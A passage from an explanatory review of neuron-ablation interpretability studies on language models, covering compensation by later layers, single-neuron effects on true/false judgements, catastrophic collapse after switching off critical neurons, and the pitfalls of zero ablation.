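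Of the 81 later units that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. They had chosen the units for their links to words for true and false, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Apart from these true-or-false verdicts, they tested only one task in GPT-2 Small, which is too little to account for all the irregular compensation on ordinary text.

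The same study has some of the best evidence that single neurons matter. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replacing one neuron's activation with its activation on the opposite statement reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 53%. In the other three models, changing two neurons reduced it by 54% to 57%. However, about half of the preference remained, and these neurons, like the skill neurons that Wang and colleagues found, may only pass on a judgement from earlier parts of the model.

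Because later parts of a model may compensate for a removed neuron, a small effect on style or translation can't rule out a larger role for that neuron. Zheng and colleagues suspected something like this when models could still recognise rhetoric without the selected neurons. Compensation is a plausible explanation, but the neurons might also not have mattered in the first place. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure whether later parts of the model changed their contributions after the ablation.

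### When switching off neurons damages everything

Removing neurons that the model needs for any coherent text makes translation fail along with everything else. Removing very few neurons may be enough to cause this. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) switched off three critical neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the model then responded to a question about the capital of France with garbled characters and broken syntax.

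Damage can also appear suddenly as more neurons are switched off. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) gradually switched off critical neurons in two models that process images and text. At one stage, the outputs contained meaningless words, but the models' comprehension was still mostly intact. Beyond a certain number of neurons, errors built up as each faulty word influenced the next, and perplexity rose at least a thousandfold.

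A random control doesn't rule out this kind of damage, so researchers also need to look for neurons that are active whatever the task. Arora and colleagues found 12 neurons that appeared in their circuits for every data set and at many positions, and excluded them by hand because they seemed to carry no information about the task.

Setting thousands of activations to zero can also put the model in a state that no real text would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that the model's behaviour then becomes hard to interpret, and recommend avoiding zero ablation. The gibberish that Llama-3-8B wrote without its type 1 transfer neurons may be partly due to this.
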